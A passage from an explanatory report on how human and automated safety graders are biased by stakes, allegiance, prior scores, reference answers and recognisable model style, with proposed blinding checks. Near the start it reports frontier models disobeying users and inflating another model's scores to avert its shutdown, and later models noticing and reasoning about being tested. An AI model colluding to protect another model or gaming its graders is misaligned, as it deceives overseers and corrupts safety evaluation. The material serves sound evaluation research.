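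All three judges date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on current models. The closest newer evidence is *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, in which models including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro disobeyed users to protect another model. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), they sometimes did this by inflating the other model's scores to keep it above a shutdown threshold. They had been told about past interactions with the model they protected, so the result doesn't show that a brief notice would sway an ordinary automated judge.

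### What people do when a grade has consequences

No published experiment seems to have told human safety graders about the stakes or the deployment setting and measured how their verdicts shift. Automated judges are a doubtful substitute for human graders. Posner (2026), in *Judge AI*, found that legally irrelevant sympathy for a party influenced human judges but not language models. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) estimated that emotional stories affected models' decisions about loans, medical triage and academic appeals about a hundred times less than framing usually affects people's decisions. If stakes work in the same way, human graders' verdicts could shift much more than the automated judges' did.

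New York's high school exit exams show how large the effect can be. Students needed 65 points out of 100 in each core subject for the standard diploma, and for years teachers graded the exams of students at their own school. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, estimate that between 2004 and 2010 these teachers inflated more than 40% of the scores that would have fallen just below a pass mark. Andrews (2016), in *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences*, reports that students were 14 times as likely to get 65 as 64 on the history exam. The teachers added the extra points to written answers, even though the state gave them detailed scoring instructions.

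Dee and colleagues describe this as deliberate, so it isn't strictly contextual bias. The motive seems to have been kindness towards students who would otherwise fail, since the practice was just as common before schools came under pressure to raise their pass rates. A safety grader might feel similarly towards colleagues who have worked on a model for a year.

New York ended the practice with two reforms. Schools had been required to regrade maths and science exams that scored from 60 to 64, which gave teachers a second chance to find missing points, but exams that scored 66 were not reviewed again. When the state banned such regrading in 2011, manipulation fell by about 80%. It disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the grading. Those teachers presumably still knew the pass mark and what failing meant, so hiding the stakes wasn't necessary once the graders had no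 connection to the students. A safety team that asks for a second opinion only on "unsafe" verdicts creates the same one-sided opportunity as the old regrading rule, because only failing results can be changed.

People may become more lenient when they know they are judging a violation, even if nothing else is at stake. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) asked online workers to apply invented rules, such as a building's restrictions on dogs. Some workers saw the rule and said whether a photograph or comment violated it. Others answered only factual questions, such as whether a dog was large, and the researchers applied the rule to their answers. The workers who judged violations directly found fewer of them. The difference was below 8 percentage points for clothing and online comments, and between 15 and 20 points for school meals and dogs.

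The two groups disagreed most on contested items, much as the automated judges disagreed most on borderline answers. Telling the fact-finders what the questions were for didn't remove the difference. This suggests that a team could get different verdicts from the same rubric by asking "Does the output contain a working command?" instead of "Did the model break the rule?" The study doesn't show which verdicts would be better, and applying a fictional dress code is very different from deciding whether to release a model.

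### Experts who believed they worked for one side

Forensic psychologists use the term adversarial allegiance for an expert's tendency to reach conclusions that favour the side that hired them. Researchers can't establish from court records that it exists, because lawyers may choose experts who already favour their side. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, avoided this problem by deceiving 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists about who had hired them.

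Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes an experiment in which experts attended free training on two tests used to assess sex offenders and agreed to score some case files for pay. When they returned three weeks later, a retired lawyer met them, claimed to represent either the prosecution or the defence, and talked for 15 minutes about the case from that side. Everyone then scored the same three main files. Only four participants guessed that the job was an experiment.

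Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they worked for the defence on a psychopathy checklist where 30 is a common threshold for concern. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs. Ordinary disagreement should produce a gap that large less than 3% of the time. The effect was weaker on the other test, which leaves less to the scorer's judgement. Murrie points out in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not every expert was biased. Experts who later saw how their scores compared tended to think that other kinds of expert were the ones vulnerable to bias.

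This is strong evidence that brief contact with an employer can change how experienced professionals score a file. But the lawyer also hinted at the answer each side wanted, so the study doesn't show the effect of the employer alone. A developer's employee who grades the company's own model may be subject to both influences, while an outside contractor may know only who is paying.

Later experiments have been less consistent. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, review two sets of studies that used the same letters from a defence lawyer or a prosecutor. Only one set produced allegiance. In their own experiment, 159 psychologists and psychology students assessed whether a child's allegation of abuse was credible. Participants hired by the defence gave it about 20 out of 100, and those hired by the victim's lawyer gave it about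 27. A third group was hired by the court, and the differences among the three groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.060).

The side did affect which evidence participants called most important. On a scale from −1 (all favouring the defence) to +1 (all favouring the victim), the two groups differed by 0.19, which was just significant (p = 0.047). The two p-values are too close for us to conclude that allegiance affects the choice of evidence but not the conclusion. Half the participants had to compare competing explanations in a structured table, which made no detectable difference to either result. Requiring graders to consider the opposite verdict may therefore do little to reduce the effect of allegiance.

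### Graders who work for the developer

Nobody seems to have run Murrie's experiment on safety graders by telling them, at random, that one developer or another had hired them. The most relevant field evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2019) describes the remedy the researchers tried, which was to assign auditors to factories at random and pay them a fixed fee from a central pool. Reports became more truthful, and the factories reduced their pollution. Money and the hope of further business probably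 explain more of the misreporting than unconscious bias does, but a developer who pays for grading creates both problems.

Outside graders aren't always independent. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, complained in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* that nobody forces AI companies to work with outside experts. A company that hires them voluntarily can choose whom to hire again, as the factories in Gujarat could. In *Frontier AI auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors disclose conflicts of interest and accept restrictions on their financial ties.

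Replacing every internal grader would also lose some expertise. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) gives the industry's view that internal teams know their systems in depth, while outsiders contribute independence. For example, an employee may recognise that a command in an agent's log could never have run, which an outsider might miss. Employees' incentives also differ. Someone whose job is to find failures may grade the company's model more harshly than an outsider would, while someone who helped build it may be more lenient.

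Employees know who employs them, but a team can hide whose output they are reading by mixing in outputs from other developers' models. This works only if the graders don't recognise their own model's style. The team can also measure allegiance by giving the same mixture to outsiders whom the developer doesn't pay. Suppose employees mark 20% of their own model's outputs and 30% of a rival's as unsafe, while outsiders mark 26% and 31%. The employees are 6 points more lenient on their own model, but only 1 point more lenient on the rival's. General leniency would affect both models about equally, so the remaining 5 points may reflect allegiance, or knowledge that employees have only about their own model. To find out which, the team can ask the employees to explain the verdicts where they disagree with the outsiders, and check whether the explanations contain facts the outsiders lacked.

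## Does seeing the expected answer or an earlier verdict pull the grade towards it?

Besides the circumstances of an output, such as the model's name, the deployment setting and the stakes, a grader may see what someone else has concluded about the output or expects to conclude. For the scan command, which a model gave to a user looking for machines with an outdated file-sharing service, this information could take four forms.

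| What the grader sees | Example | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | "A safe response explains how to turn the service off and gives no scan command" | A standard, and sometimes facts the grader lacks |
| Another grader's score | "Previous score: 2 out of 5" | One person's opinion of this output |
| Automated judge's suggestion | "Suggested verdict: unsafe", perhaps with reasons | A model's opinion, with mistakes that may recur on similar outputs |
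| Label announcing the expected result | A folder named "successful attacks" | Only what the evaluation's designers expect |

Anchoring is psychologists' term for the pull that a number or answer seen first has on later judgments. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% when it stopped at 65.

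The number on the wheel was unrelated to Africa, but an earlier grade usually carries some information about the output, so a grader who moves towards it may become more accurate. However, a manager who treats the new grade as an independent second opinion will then count the earlier grade twice.

### People who review a model's suggestions

The most detailed experiment on human annotators was about conversations, not safety. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, fixed their hypotheses in advance and collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 online workers. In the main part, workers read 200 excerpts from community discussions in New York about Covid and vaccination, and chose which of 20 themes applied to each. Five workers judged each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

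One group worked unaided. The others saw the themes GPT-4 had chosen, as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

| Measure | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's themes that a majority of workers also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's themes that all five workers chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Excerpts given the theme "basing decisions on data" (plain list) | 4 | 19 |
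| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the workers' labels (plain list) | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The suggestions saved no time, although workers may have spent some of the extra seconds on an added question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, with small to medium effects, but they did no better on the questions that checked their understanding. Marking the list as AI-generated made little difference to the overlap with GPT-4, which stayed between 81% and 87% in all three formats.

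These workers were not experts, and they agreed only weakly to moderately when they worked alone. GPT-4's suggestions may have included themes they had missed. Schroeder and colleagues treated the majority label from unaided workers as correct, so their experiment shows that the suggestions changed the labels but not whether the labels got worse.

### Why assisted labels flatter the model

GPT-4's F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, with no change in its answers, when the people who produced the answer key had seen those answers first. A small invented example shows how this can mislead a team deciding whether its automated judge is good enough to replace human graders.

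Suppose human graders and the judge mark the same 100 outputs safe or unsafe. They agree on 70, and all 70 shared verdicts are correct. Of the 30 where they disagree, the humans are right on 18 and the judge on 12. The humans' accuracy is therefore 88% and the judge's is 82%, but the judge scores only 70% when measured against the humans' verdicts.

Now suppose the graders see the judge's verdicts before entering their own, and switch to the judge's verdict in 20 of the 30 disagreements without being able to tell which ones the judge got right. They abandon 12 correct verdicts and 8 wrong ones, so their accuracy falls from 88% to 84%. But their verdicts now match the judge's on 90 outputs. The team uses the graders' verdicts as the answer key, so it reports that the judge is 90% accurate when its true accuracy is still 82%.

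Testing a different model from the one that made the suggestions may remove only part of the problem. Llama 3.1 agreed with GPT-4 more closely (F1 of 0.62) than either model agreed with the unaided workers. If models share tendencies, labels biased towards one will also be biased towards the other.

### Suggestions that are wrong

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, studied tasks closer to safety grading. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. Some people worked alone. Others saw three candidate answers from a Claude Sonnet model, each with a short rationale, or worked through smaller questions that a Gemini model had often already answered.

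Help from a model barely changed people's overall accuracy, which was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet and 64.5% with Gemini. But on the questions the model got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini, while it rose on the questions the model got right. People's answers had moved towards the model's, which made them less useful as a check on it.

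In one set of detailed agent plans, people working alone recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans. People with help called more plans safe. They recognised 81.2% or 84.9% of the unsafe plans and were more accurate on the safe ones. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups of raters could account for some of the change.

A suggestion can contain evidence, reasoning and a verdict, and these don't affect people equally. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini, with different amounts of help from an AI fact-checker. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence.

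Without help, people were right about 71.3% of the sentences that the fact-checker got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. Showing them only its search results and quotations raised their accuracy to 79.3% when the fact-checker was right and did not reduce it when the fact-checker was wrong (64.0%). Adding its reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the fact-checker was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Explanations may make people more likely to follow a suggestion. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people annotating sleep recordings were swayed more by suggestions that came with an explanation.

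In a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice, showing them quotations as evidence no longer helped. Showing them the reasoning, verdict and confidence together made them less accurate than they were alone.

The design of the form also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Those who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion accepted more wrong suggestions. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect, and it made no lasting difference whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

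This affects how a team should apply Linear Sequential Unmasking, which makes a recorded judgement harder to change. If the automated judge's verdict is recorded first, the judge's mistakes will be harder to correct. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to decide before seeing it. Grading interfaces that reveal automated scores last are based on the same idea.

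### Random scores beside a face

Nobody can say how far a grader should move towards a useful suggestion, but it should ignore a random one. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 American adults a surveillance image of an armed robber beside photographs of three men. Each photograph had a randomly assigned score of 98, 90 or 84, presented as a facial recognition program's confidence in the match.

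On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave the man with the score of 98 an average similarity of 4.21, compared with 3.58 for the man with 90 and 3.20 for the man with 84. But the scores had no effect on whom participants picked as the robber. Of the 110 who picked somebody, 34.5% chose the man with 98, 31.8% the man with 90 and 33.6% the man with 84.

The first photograph was always shown with the score of 98 and the last with the score of 84, so the order of the photographs may explain part of the difference in ratings. Only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two mistakes on a check of whether they remembered what they had read, so some may hardly have noticed the scores.

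Stewart and Kukucka also describe an experiment with working fingerprint examiners, in which researchers shuffled the list of possible matches from a database search. Examiners spent longer on the print at the top of the list and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. A machine's ranking can therefore influence trained people's decisions as well as their impressions.

If safety graders respond like the participants in the face experiment, a suggested score could shift their severity ratings without changing their choice between safe and unsafe. That shift could still change the verdict if a team uses a cut-off to turn ratings into verdicts.

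### Automated judges that see an earlier score

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar experiment on eight automated judges. Each judge scored the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the judge saw only the task, the text and the rubric. In another, it also saw a note that described the text as a revision and gave the number of attempts and a "prior score", which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark.

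Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points on average, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. Two Llama models hardly changed their scores.

If the judges had anchored on the number, a prior score of 1 should have lowered grades more than a prior score of 3.9. When the researchers tested this with GPT-4.1, the two scores had about the same effect on its grades for one piece of creative writing, but its grade for one summary rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score. The judges may have reacted partly to the number and partly to being told that the text had failed before. Every prior score was a failing one, so the experiment can't show whether a high score would have raised grades.

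The researchers also tested the effect of showing an earlier verdict, using business messages that people had sorted into three classes, from compliant to prohibited. An earlier classifier had got about half of them wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those mistakes when it reviewed them without seeing the classifier's label, but only 11.3% when it saw the label, or 48% fewer.

When the classifier had labelled a message correctly, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a false label instead. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these messages correctly on its own, and it switched to the false label on 17 of them (10.18%). The researchers never showed it a correct label, which might have improved its verdicts, so these results measure the harm from a wrong earlier verdict, not the overall effect of showing earlier verdicts.

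Telling the judge to ignore the note prevented the loss of accuracy in the test with false labels. It didn't help in a scoring test on one summary, where the score dropped by 0.43 points without the instruction and 0.46 with it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63. As with model names, deleting the information is safer than asking the judge to ignore it.

### Labels that announce the result

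An expected result can get into a judge's instructions by accident. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models, like people, see intentions in the movements of animated triangles. Models described the animations, and three automated judges scored each description from 0 to 5 for how much intention it attributed to the triangles.

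The judges' instructions originally gave an expected score for each animation, such as 4 to 5 when one triangle was coaxing or deceiving the other. That range came from the average for typical adults, 4.3, and the researchers then compared the models' scores with the same average. A judge whose scores shifted towards the expected ones would have made the models look more human than they were. The researchers recognised that this made the comparison partly circular, so they removed the expected scores and had the judges score the same descriptions again.

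The average for those animations fell from 2.46 to 2.31, and from 2.33 to 2.25 when the models had seen the images in another format. The expected score had narrowed the gap between models and adults by less than a tenth, and the conclusion that models attribute too little intention did not change.

*Structured but Fragile* (Malacaria and Zhang, 2026) found a much larger effect. Four automated judges rated strategies for defending computer networks on a six-point scale from "very bad" to "excellent". A deliberately poor strategy averaged 1.76 under a neutral name and 3.44, between "average" and "good", under the name "optimal defender". Calling the best strategy "poor" lowered its score by only 0.44, from 4.82.

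The poor strategy with the flattering name beat the best strategy with a neutral name in 26% of comparisons. This rose to 43% without the instruction to focus on reducing risk, and to 71% when judges also gave numbers instead of categories. The label doesn't fully explain the 71%, because under those looser instructions the poor strategy already averaged 3.32 with a neutral name. But the label still added about 2 points in both looser versions, compared with 1.68 in the strict one.

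The difference between the two studies may come from how easily a judge can check the claim. A judge can tell whether a description mentions coaxing by reading it. Finding the best defence means tracing many routes through a network, and a judge that can't do this reliably may reasonably trust a label indicating that somebody has, but its score then can't be used to check that claim. Many safety verdicts are also hard to check, such as whether a set of chemical instructions would work.

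### When a reference answer helps

Hiding every prepared answer would do some harm, because a grader who doesn't know the subject may need one. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured the benefit and harm for an automated judge on two tasks. One was to spot false answers to factual questions, each with a single correct answer. The other was to spot errors in summaries of news articles. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. Guessing would score 0.5.

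| What the judge saw besides the output | Factual questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No source or reference | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| Source text | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| Reference answer | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| Both | 0.903 | 0.618 |

For factual questions, the reference answer helped the judge more than the source text did. Part of this gain was almost automatic, since a correct output repeats the reference. For summaries, adding a correct reference to the article made the judge much worse. It wrongly flagged 70% of sound sentences, up from 31% with the article alone. A good summary can include facts that the reference leaves out, and the judge seems to have treated those facts as errors.

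An automated judge of legal answers made a similar mistake in *Beyond Case Law* (2026). When the official answer was short, the judge tended to mark down responses that gave more specific detail, although human evaluators accepted them.

When the reference answer is wrong, a judge may disregard it instead of being pulled towards it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen automated judges false reference answers and told them to grade by the reference, which meant passing any output that repeated the false answer. On science questions with a randomly substituted answer, GPT-4o's grading matched the reference only 49.8% of the time, down from 98.5% with the true answer, because it often relied on its own knowledge instead. GPT-5's rate fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

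Lee and colleagues count GPT-4o's behaviour as a failure, and it is one when the judge's knowledge is out of date and the reference is right. When the reference is wrong, a judge that follows it more closely does more damage, because it carries the error into every grade. A team using a judge like GPT-5 should therefore check its reference answers more carefully.

The judges in Lee's experiment resisted a wrong answer, while GPT-4.1 often went along with a wrong label on business messages. Lee's judges already had firm beliefs about the facts, whereas deciding whether a message is compliant or "drifting" takes interpretation. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reviews this research and similarly concludes that how far a model follows a signal depends on the task and the form of the signal. Safety verdicts usually involve interpretation, so the results for business messages are probably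 the better guide.

A judge may form its own expected answer even when the reference is hidden. In Kumar and colleagues' study, a judge given neither source nor reference wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and answer, and 20% when it saw only the answer. The researchers suspect that the question prompted the judge to generate its own answer and grade against that, but they could not be sure because the wording of the instructions also differed. A human expert who reads the question may also grade against their own answer.

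### Why safety questions rarely have a reference answer

A factual question can have one correct answer, but many responses to a risky request can be acceptable. A model asked for the scan command could refuse, explain how to turn the outdated service off, ask who owns the network, or give the command with a warning. The experiment with news summaries suggests that a judge shown one of these as the reference answer might penalise the others.

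People also disagree about how harmful a response is. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of how misinformation affects models, two people independently graded the harm in 60 replies and gave different grades to 18 of them. Only two of these disagreements crossed the threshold that mattered for the main result. But using either person's grades as the reference would have treated one opinion as the correct answer. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty benchmarks for safety-related tasks with reliable answers and kept eight. Missing or doubtful answer keys were only one of their reasons for rejecting the rest.

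Safety benchmarks usually have an expected verdict, which follows from the category of the prompt. If the category is "cyberattack", the designers expect before any model has responded that a refusal will be safe and an answer unsafe. But a model may comply but give instructions that could never work, or it may refuse and then mention the one detail an attacker was missing. A grader who starts from the category is likely to get both cases wrong.

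Teams can often give graders the facts they need without the verdict. For the scan command, a network specialist could tell them that it works as written, and that it lists vulnerable machines but doesn't break into them. Graders who know little about networks need these facts, and they can still decide for themselves whether the answer was acceptable. A note that reads "unsafe, because the command works" would give them one of these facts, but also the verdict.

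## Can graders work out what has been hidden from them?

Leaving a fact out of a grader's file hides it only if the grader can't infer it from the output. DNA analysts rarely have this problem, because they don't recognise people by their DNA profiles and nothing in a sample shows whom the police suspect. But a safety grader may have read thousands of outputs and remember how particular models write.

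Suppose a team gives a grader the log of an agent that deleted a folder, after removing the model's name and the deployment setting. The agent found the folder with a tool called "patient_records", so the setting is probably a hospital. In its closing message, the agent says it is Claude and that the task looks like a test. The user had asked it to delete the folder before an inspector arrived, so the test's designers probably expect the verdict "unsafe". The grader has worked out both hidden facts, along with the agent's suspicion and the likely expected verdict, which the team never thought to hide.

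Forensic evidence can also reveal hidden context. A wound to the back of the head may suggest homicide to an examiner who hasn't read the case file, and many participants in the gunshot experiment ruled homicide after seeing only the autopsy photographs. *Methods of Blinding in Reports of Randomized Controlled Trials Assessing Pharmacologic Treatments* describes a similar problem in medicine, a trial of zinc for the common cold in which masking failed because zinc has a distinctive taste. AI grading has the same problem to a greater degree, because a page of text usually contains many clues of different kinds.

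### Recognising a model by its writing

Unblinding happens when someone discovers or correctly infers what a study tried to hide. To measure how reliably a text reveals which model wrote it, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) on 10,000 outputs from each of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It identified the right model for 97.1% of new outputs, compared with 20% expected from guessing. They then altered the texts to see which clues mattered.

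| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full outputs | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with "xxx" in place of the text | 73.1% |
| Another model's paraphrase | 91.4% |
| A Chinese translation | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Word choice alone often reveals which model wrote a text. GPT-4o tended to use "certainly" and "overall", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on". A much simpler program that looked only at single words and pairs of words still identified the model with 85.5% accuracy. In a test on four smaller models, limiting answers to 100 words reduced accuracy only from 96.3% to 93%, and the first word or word fragment alone gave about 50% accuracy.

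These figures probably overstate what a person could do with altered text. Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier on each kind of alteration, so the one that recognised paraphrases had already seen thousands of them. A grader who knows only Claude's usual style hasn't had that training. The method was also less accurate at telling similar models apart, scoring 59.8% among four sizes of the same Qwen model, where guessing would score 25%.

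Newer language models can identify who wrote a text without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave five models stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers and asked who had written each one. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so for 59%. The clues the models mentioned included Claude's spaces around dashes and Gemini's mix of curly and straight quotation marks.

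They were much worse at identifying the other eight developers, where the best of the five was right 35% of the time. They were also much worse at naming the exact model. Claude Fable 5.2 did so for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and it usually named an older model from the same developer.

Desai and colleagues told the models to look for an author, so their results don't show that an automated judge does this while grading. A team can't find out simply by asking the judge, because a judge that can't name the author may still be responding to the style. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models' internal representations contained the clues that separate human from AI writing, but several models that had to choose between the two labelled human writing as AI and AI writing as human.

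### How well people do

People seem to be much worse at this than classifiers. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 participants couldn't reliably distinguish news articles written by people from those written by six language models, although participants who claimed more expertise did better. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which even applied linguists failed to make this distinction with research abstracts.

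Two raters in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) had more success at spotting AI use in survey answers. Automatic checks flagged 80% of the participants the raters suspected, but also flagged 11 others whom the raters accepted. The researchers thought the raters did well mainly because few participants had tried to disguise their use of AI.

None of these studies tested whether people can tell which model wrote a text, which is what a safety team needs to know. Experienced graders may do better than members of the public because they see the same models repeatedly and tend to know which few models, perhaps only three, are in the evaluation. Even a long list of candidates can help. When Desai and colleagues had Fable 5.2 identify who wrote anonymous peer reviews, giving it a list of 3,672 possible reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%.

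### Remarks about being tested

A model can also reveal the setting by commenting on it. Beatrice Nolan reported in Fortune (*‘I think you’re testing me’*, 2025) that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. One of its responses to safety researchers included the line "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

Models now commonly remark on being tested or graded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or reward it. The trade publication Forkast reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research found awareness of being tested in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026) says that the card for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reports more signs of this awareness.

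Many of these remarks about being tested occur in the model's reasoning, so a grader who reads the answer first won't see them until later. If one appears in the answer, deleting it could remove important evidence, since an agent that leaves a patient's folder alone because it suspects a test may behave differently in a real hospital. But the remark may also make a grader more lenient towards an agent that did delete the folder, on the grounds that no real patient lost anything. Nor is it reliable evidence that the agent was being tested, since a model can mistake real work for a test. A team could first give graders a version without the remark and ask whether the agent broke the rule, then show them the full text and ask what the model seems to have believed.

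### Measuring unblinding

Medical researchers test for unblinding by asking people to guess which treatment a patient received, with "don't know" as an option. An index that the biostatistician Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed in 2004 summarises the guesses for each condition separately:

Bang's index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all guesses, including "don't know"

The index is 1 if every guess is right, −1 if every guess is wrong, and 0 if right and wrong guesses balance.

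Suppose graders read 100 outputs from Model A and 100 from Model B, and guess which model wrote each. For Model A's outputs, 60 guesses are right, 20 are wrong and 20 are "don't know", so the index is (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.40. Whether this shows unblinding depends on the guesses for Model B. If the index for Model B is also 0.40, graders can tell the models apart. If they instead guess "A" for 60 of Model B's outputs and "B" for 20, the index for Model B is (20 − 60) / 100 = −0.40. In that case they can't tell the models apart, because they guess "A" equally often for both.

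In *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025) describe an acupuncture trial. All 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed that it was real, which gives a blinding index of 1. But 19 of the 21 who had the sham version also guessed that it was real, which gives an index of −0.81. Patients mostly believed they had received the real treatment, whichever they got.

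Researchers often treat index values between −0.2 and 0.2 as a sign of good masking. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues call such cut-offs ad hoc and prefer to report confidence intervals. For the 0.40 above, the 95% interval is about 0.24 to 0.56 if the 100 guesses are independent. The guesses won't be independent if three graders made them all, so a team should also calculate the index for each grader. In *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back possible?*, one of three assessors answered "I do not know" every time, while another had indices of 0.27 and −0.23.

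Bang's index suits a choice between two conditions. If graders guessed at random among five models, they would be right 20% of the time and wrong 80%, which gives an index of −0.60 instead of 0. A team could instead ask them a question with two possible answers, such as whether the output came from the company's own model.

Two medical trials show that experts can remain masked when they compare AI with human work. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023), cardiologists reviewed measurements of heart function that an AI or a sonographer had made. They guessed the source correctly in 32% of cases and wrongly in 24%, and were unsure about the rest, so the two indices were only 0.07 and 0.09. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), senior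 radiologists guessed whether an AI or a junior doctor had prepared scans of newborns' brains. Both indices were within about 0.03 of zero. But these experts saw standard images and measurements, which leave much less room for personal style than a page of prose.

### When the grade causes the guess

A correct guess doesn't prove that the grader's beliefs about the author affected the verdict. The verdict may have led to the guess instead.

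Suppose Model A produces 90 safe outputs out of 100 and Model B produces 60. The graders don't recognise either model's writing, and they mark every output correctly. Afterwards they guess which model wrote each output. They know Model A has the better reputation, so they guess "A" for every safe output and "B" for every unsafe one. For Model A they are right 90 times and wrong 10 times, an index of 0.80. For Model B they are right 40 times and wrong 60 times, an index of −0.20. The two indices add up to 0.60, whereas the sum would average zero for graders who couldn't tell the models apart. The masking seems to have failed, even though the graders based their verdicts only on the outputs.

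In *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026) asked women in an infertility trial whether they had received a real procedure on the womb or a placebo. Among those who first guessed at the end of the study, 14 of the 17 who had conceived thought the procedure was real, compared with 44 of the 119 who had not. The procedure had no detectable effect on pregnancy, so the women were inferring their treatment from whether they had conceived.

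The cardiologists may have done something similar, since He and colleagues asked them to guess the source after each review. They changed the AI's measurements by about 3.5 percentage points on average when they guessed a source, but by only 1.9 points when they were unsure. Perhaps finding a mistake gave them an idea of who had made it. But the gap was much smaller for the sonographers' measurements.

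Graders should therefore guess what was hidden both before and after they record a verdict. The verdict can't have caused the earlier guess, although a grader who has read the output will already have some impression of its quality. Comparing the two guesses shows how much grading changed the grader's mind. Lin and colleagues asked for guesses before the diagnosis, which is one reason their result is easier to interpret.

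Asking graders to guess what was hidden may itself prompt them to look for clues. A safety team could check for this by adapting Lensen and colleagues' design, which randomly assigned half the women to guess both early and at the end, and the other half to guess only at the end. The team would assign its graders the same way, then compare the two groups' verdicts on the same outputs. If the verdicts differ by more than chance would explain, the early question has probably affected the grading.

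A grader's correct guess may be harmless, even if it comes early. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists rated answers written by other therapists and by language models, and their ability to tell the two apart did not significantly predict their ratings. CONSORT, the reporting guideline for medical trials, dropped its recommendation to report tests of masking because, as Lensen and colleagues explain, the effect of unblinding on behaviour matters more than whether unblinding occurred. For safety graders, the relevant effect is a change in the verdict. A team can use Bang's index to see that bias is possible, but not to measure it.

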